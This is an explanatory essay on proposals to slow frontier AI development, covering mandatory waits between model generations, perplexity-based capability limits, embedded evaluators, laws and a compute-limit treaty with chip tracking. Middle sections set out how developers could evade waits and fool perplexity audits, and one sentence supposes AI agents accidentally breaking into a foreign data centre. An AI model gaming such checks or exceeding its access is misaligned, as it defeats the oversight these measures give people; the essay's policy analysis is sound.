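Suppose a company finishes a model that is much better at AI research than its predecessor. Today it could immediately put thousands of copies to work on the next model. Under the rule, it could use the new model for safety research, but for two or three months only people and older models could work on making its successor more capable. People would have time to study the new model before it influenced the next one. Finishing a month before a rival would also give the company less of an advantage, because it could not immediately use its new model to pull further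 ahead.

A compulsory wait would also stop Ord's "generation time" from shrinking without limit. If a company had to wait 60 days after every model, it could complete at most about six generations a year, each using the one before. With a 90-day wait, it could complete at most four. This would rule out the kind of singularity Ord describes, though progress could still be very fast if each generation were a large improvement.

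Anthropic's 14-day trial would allow up to 26 model generations a year. New frontier models currently take months to develop, so the trial will hardly slow the company unless development becomes much faster. Safety and security research is exempt, provided the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the slowdown Amodei offers hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In his view, Amodei has offered to slow to 85 km/h, when the only safe choice is to stop the car.

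Häggström supposes that after self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six of the 14-day waits in Anthropic's trial would add up to 12 weeks. Six of the 60 to 90-day waits in the law Amodei proposes would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is closer to the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models would keep working during each wait. The law could make a noticeable difference, but the trial is too short to matter much except as practice.

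### How a company could get around the wait

The exemption for safety work is the easiest way around the rule. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also a better research assistant. A company could describe a lot of ordinary development as alignment work, and often partly believe it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work.

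A company could also avoid the wait by manipulating the dates. Anthropic's 14 days begin when training ends, so a company with the same rule could keep a model officially in training for another month and use unfinished versions of it for research. It could also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable". Or it could have the new model write training material during its permitted safety work, then use this material to improve an older model not subject to the wait.

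An evaluator inside the company could catch some of this by reading the records of what each model was used for. Judging whether a project was really about safety would be much harder, particularly if the evaluator had to rely on the company's staff to explain it.

### Pachocki's shared limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on a level of capability and promise not to pass it until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for going further is a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitoring, which he expects to work less well as models improve.

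Pachocki wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He believes that most surprising new abilities come from progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. He thinks later training mainly makes use of those abilities.

To measure perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has not seen. At each point they record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

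L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is eᴸ. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 once and 1/8 the next time, its perplexity over those two tokens is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better predictions.

OpenAI published scores on a fixed sample of its internal computer code. The last column below assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

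| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| An OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the last range is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants. He has not said where the limit should be and admits he does not know which abilities would appear there.

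The strongest evidence for the measure is OpenAI's experience with mathematics. Pachocki says groundbreaking results began to appear once the company upgraded to a model with a score of about 0.76. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz accepts this account but points out that many other things about the models were improving at the same time, so better prediction may not have caused the results.

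### What perplexity misses

The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models came out almost three years apart but had similar scores on OpenAI's own graph. Most of the progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Pachocki lists this weakness himself, according to Mint's *Explained*, and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

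Companies are also hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.90, the second will score about 0.69 and seem to have reached the range Pachocki is worried about. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are.

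Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested solving this problem by measuring the loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how a company splits words into tokens. Microsoft could publish a directly comparable score for MAI-2 only because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test. Outsiders can't check either company's figures this way because they don't have the code.

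Cheating is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing a Z, so it would satisfy any limit. A company could cheat less obviously by having its model give a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a token that appears once in every 200 tokens, which alone would add about 0.23 to the model's log-perplexity. A model with a true log-perplexity of 0.68 would then score about the same as GPT-4.

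Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model further to bring out its hidden ability. But Larsen and colleagues warn that it may not always be clear what counts as cheating. A company might have a good technical reason to train its models for something other than predicting the next token.

Even an honest company could become more dangerous while obeying the limit. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Researchers could also keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using. Once the limit was lifted, or if someone broke it, a company could use all of these methods in one model and produce a sudden jump in capability. Thieves could also steal the unused methods.

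Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that the months gained may outweigh the faster progress afterwards, especially if companies lift the limit gradually. They would much prefer the proposal if it also restricted research on new pretraining methods.

Publishing perplexity scores could make the race more dangerous even if nobody cheats. The scores show how close rivals are but don't measure how careful they are, and in Armstrong's model, a leader that learns a rival is close behind has more reason to cut its precautions. Publishing them is most useful together with an agreed limit, and could be harmful without one.

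### An agreement between companies, or a law?

OpenAI adopted Pachocki's idea in an essay by Altman and Brockman on 30 November, the day of Amodei's proposal. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would first have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

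The two companies differ mainly on who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI relies on standards agreed between developers and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI does not say who would verify compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the standards. Amodei wants a law, because a single company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger everyone. He has praised the publication of perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure.

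An agreement between companies might be quicker, but it may still need government help, because competitors that jointly decide to slow down may break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants governments to help arrange talks between companies and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety.

Securities law can also discourage openness. Anthropic was in a quiet period after its share sale until 14 December, and publishing a new measure of its progress during that time could have caused legal trouble. Mowshowitz suggests this may be why it had not matched OpenAI's disclosure. But Anthropic's October prospectus did disclose a training delay of more than a month, before Amodei announced it to the public. Tech Trenches believes the delay was real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

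### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to accept them too. Amodei's plan gives the evaluators access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and lets them publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. He compares the arrangement to bank supervision.

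This would have helped with the Hugging Face incident, where the outside investigators arrived after the damage was done. An evaluator who was already there might have questioned the decision to restart the tests. Evaluators could also check a company's claims about its delays, which would reassure a rival that was considering a delay of its own.

So far, companies have given evaluators less access than promised. thezvi reports that they let evaluators in but don't treat them fully like employees, partly to protect valuable secrets. Evaluators in a voluntary scheme also can't stop a training run, and a company can end the arrangement if it becomes inconvenient. Amodei's law would make access compulsory and give officials the power to act on what evaluators find.

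A requirement to write risk reports is even easier to meet in name only. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 law and a separate scaling policy of its own.

### Laws and agreements already in place

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, which is when developers would use one model to help build the next.

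In the United States, the main rules come from states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company worth over $1 trillion. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei and Mowshowitz both oppose a federal law that would broadly prevent states from regulating frontier AI.

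The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is national but voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Nobody can enforce it in court, so companies would keep to it mainly to avoid the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. It could still be a basis for something stronger. Altman has argued that limits based on perplexity would serve its goals.

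In late September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, along with a dialogue that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Axios, they planned to hold the next exchange in November at the latest. The channel could help if American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese data centre, but only after the company responsible had noticed. It does not limit what AI systems either country may build.

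### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty with much stronger limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence. They believe nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a regulator could not tell a company how to build one safely. Their treaty would stop AI progress, potentially for decades, before AI could automate AI research. People could keep using existing systems.

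The United States and China would lead the agreement and persuade or pressure other countries to join. It limits the total number of calculations a developer may use to train a model:

- Below 10²², a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

The upper limit is so strict that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the limit would allow. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

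Limiting computing is not enough, because methods improve. At the rate of improvement Davidson and colleagues estimated, a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what had taken nine times as many two years earlier. The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance frontier AI or make the rules harder to enforce.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would give up some benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that an authority with this much power could abuse it. They accept that governments do not currently want such an agreement, and propose reaching it in stages.

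*AI 2040: Plan A* also aims for a joint slowdown by the United States and China. A reader commenting on Fist and Khan's article calls the plan "zero-trust" and says it includes specific measures to win support from the rest of the world. Under such a plan, each side relies on what it can verify rather than on the other's promises. This matters because Katzke and Futerman's hopeful version of the race depends on each country believing that the other will hold back.

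### Counting chips, and what inspectors could miss

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Inspectors can therefore check compliance with a treaty by finding out where the chips are and what they are used for. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use and whistleblowers, and tracking new chips from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building.

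An H100 chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them hidden in a small room would pass the lower limit of 10²² calculations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. One such room is therefore not much of a threat. A hundred rooms, with 1,600 chips worth about $50 million, could in theory reach the upper limit in two weeks if they worked together efficiently, though slow connections between them would make this much harder. Because this is still possible, inspectors would have to trace almost every chip, including those sold before the treaty began.

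Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing. The treaty allows people to run existing models but not to train large new ones. Training and running a model can look similar from outside, though, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when customers use it. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips, and later add tamper-resistant monitoring to the chips. Much of that technology still needs development, so Fist and Khan want the government to fund it before anyone decides to use it.

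Research would be the hardest thing to police. A small team can develop a better training method without a large data centre, and the evidence may fit on a laptop. Scher and colleagues point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but those fields generally need unusual materials or equipment, while useful AI experiments can run on a few chips that nobody monitors.

The waiting period is hard to verify from outside for a similar reason. A company obeying it would run the same chips at the same speed as a company breaking it. Only someone with access to the companies' internal records could tell them apart, so a foreign government would have to trust the evaluators or send its own.

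### Would rivals abroad gain?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. They therefore argue for a global treaty, though opponents see the same estimates as a reason not to slow down at all.

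The objection is weaker against a short wait than against a long pause. Mowshowitz also distinguishes catching up with American models from surpassing them, and doubts that China would surpass them quickly. Amodei would combine his rules with tighter controls on chips, to protect the lead that makes the wait possible.

Fist and Khan likewise list a larger American lead among the goals of their plan. One reader objected that this seems to require speeding up the same capabilities that Fist and Khan want to be able to slow. Export controls avoid this problem by slowing China instead, but China may be less willing to join a treaty with a country that is trying to hold it back.

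### Who would write the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would entrench the biggest companies, because they can afford lawyers and so would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, but only until they became serious competitors.

This objection applies mainly to audits and licences, which cost a small company proportionally more. A waiting period instead delays whoever has the newest, most capable model and gives competitors time to catch up, so Anthropic would be unlikely to ask for one if it wanted only to protect its position.

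Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The worry is reasonable, because an ambitious leader would find it very useful to control which companies may train powerful models. Amodei would require clear procedures for blocking a model. Courts and several independent agencies could add protection, much as Davidson and colleagues want several bodies to supervise military AI.

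Even honest regulators may choose bad rules and obstruct progress if they act before they understand the risks. But careful research could take decades, and the danger might arrive first. Karnofsky (2024) describes this dilemma in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* and suggests treating safety practices like early versions of software, which companies release, test and keep improving.

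This suits company policies better than laws, which legislatures seldom revise quickly. As a compromise, Amodei would put the principles in law and let an agency set the thresholds and extend the waits. The agency could then correct its mistakes, but it would need the kind of discretion that Le Pogam distrusts.

### The case for going faster

People who want faster development argue first that a delay would hold back AI's benefits. Better AI could cure diseases, create new industries and help defend computer networks. Amodei takes this argument seriously too. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

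A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, postponing that by six months would lead to about 3 million more deaths. With 8 billion people at risk, the slowdown would still save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that six months of research would not reduce it, can accept these numbers and still want to go faster.

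Fist and Khan argue that slowing the automation of AI research need not delay the benefits of AI by the same amount. Companies could move staff and chips to tools for medicine and science, and to defences against attacks. Supporters of faster progress could answer that the most valuable discoveries may need the more capable models that a slowdown would postpone. Investors may also stop a company from using its computing power for less profitable work.

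People also disagree about whether AI has started to speed up its own development. OpenAI's perplexity scores improved sharply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's index of capabilities showed no recent acceleration in August. An emergency brake is less needed if nothing unusual is happening, but it takes time to build, so Fist and Khan recommend preparing one now while leaving open whether to use it. Even if the danger turned out to be small, little would be lost by developing verification methods that work and gathering better information about automated research.
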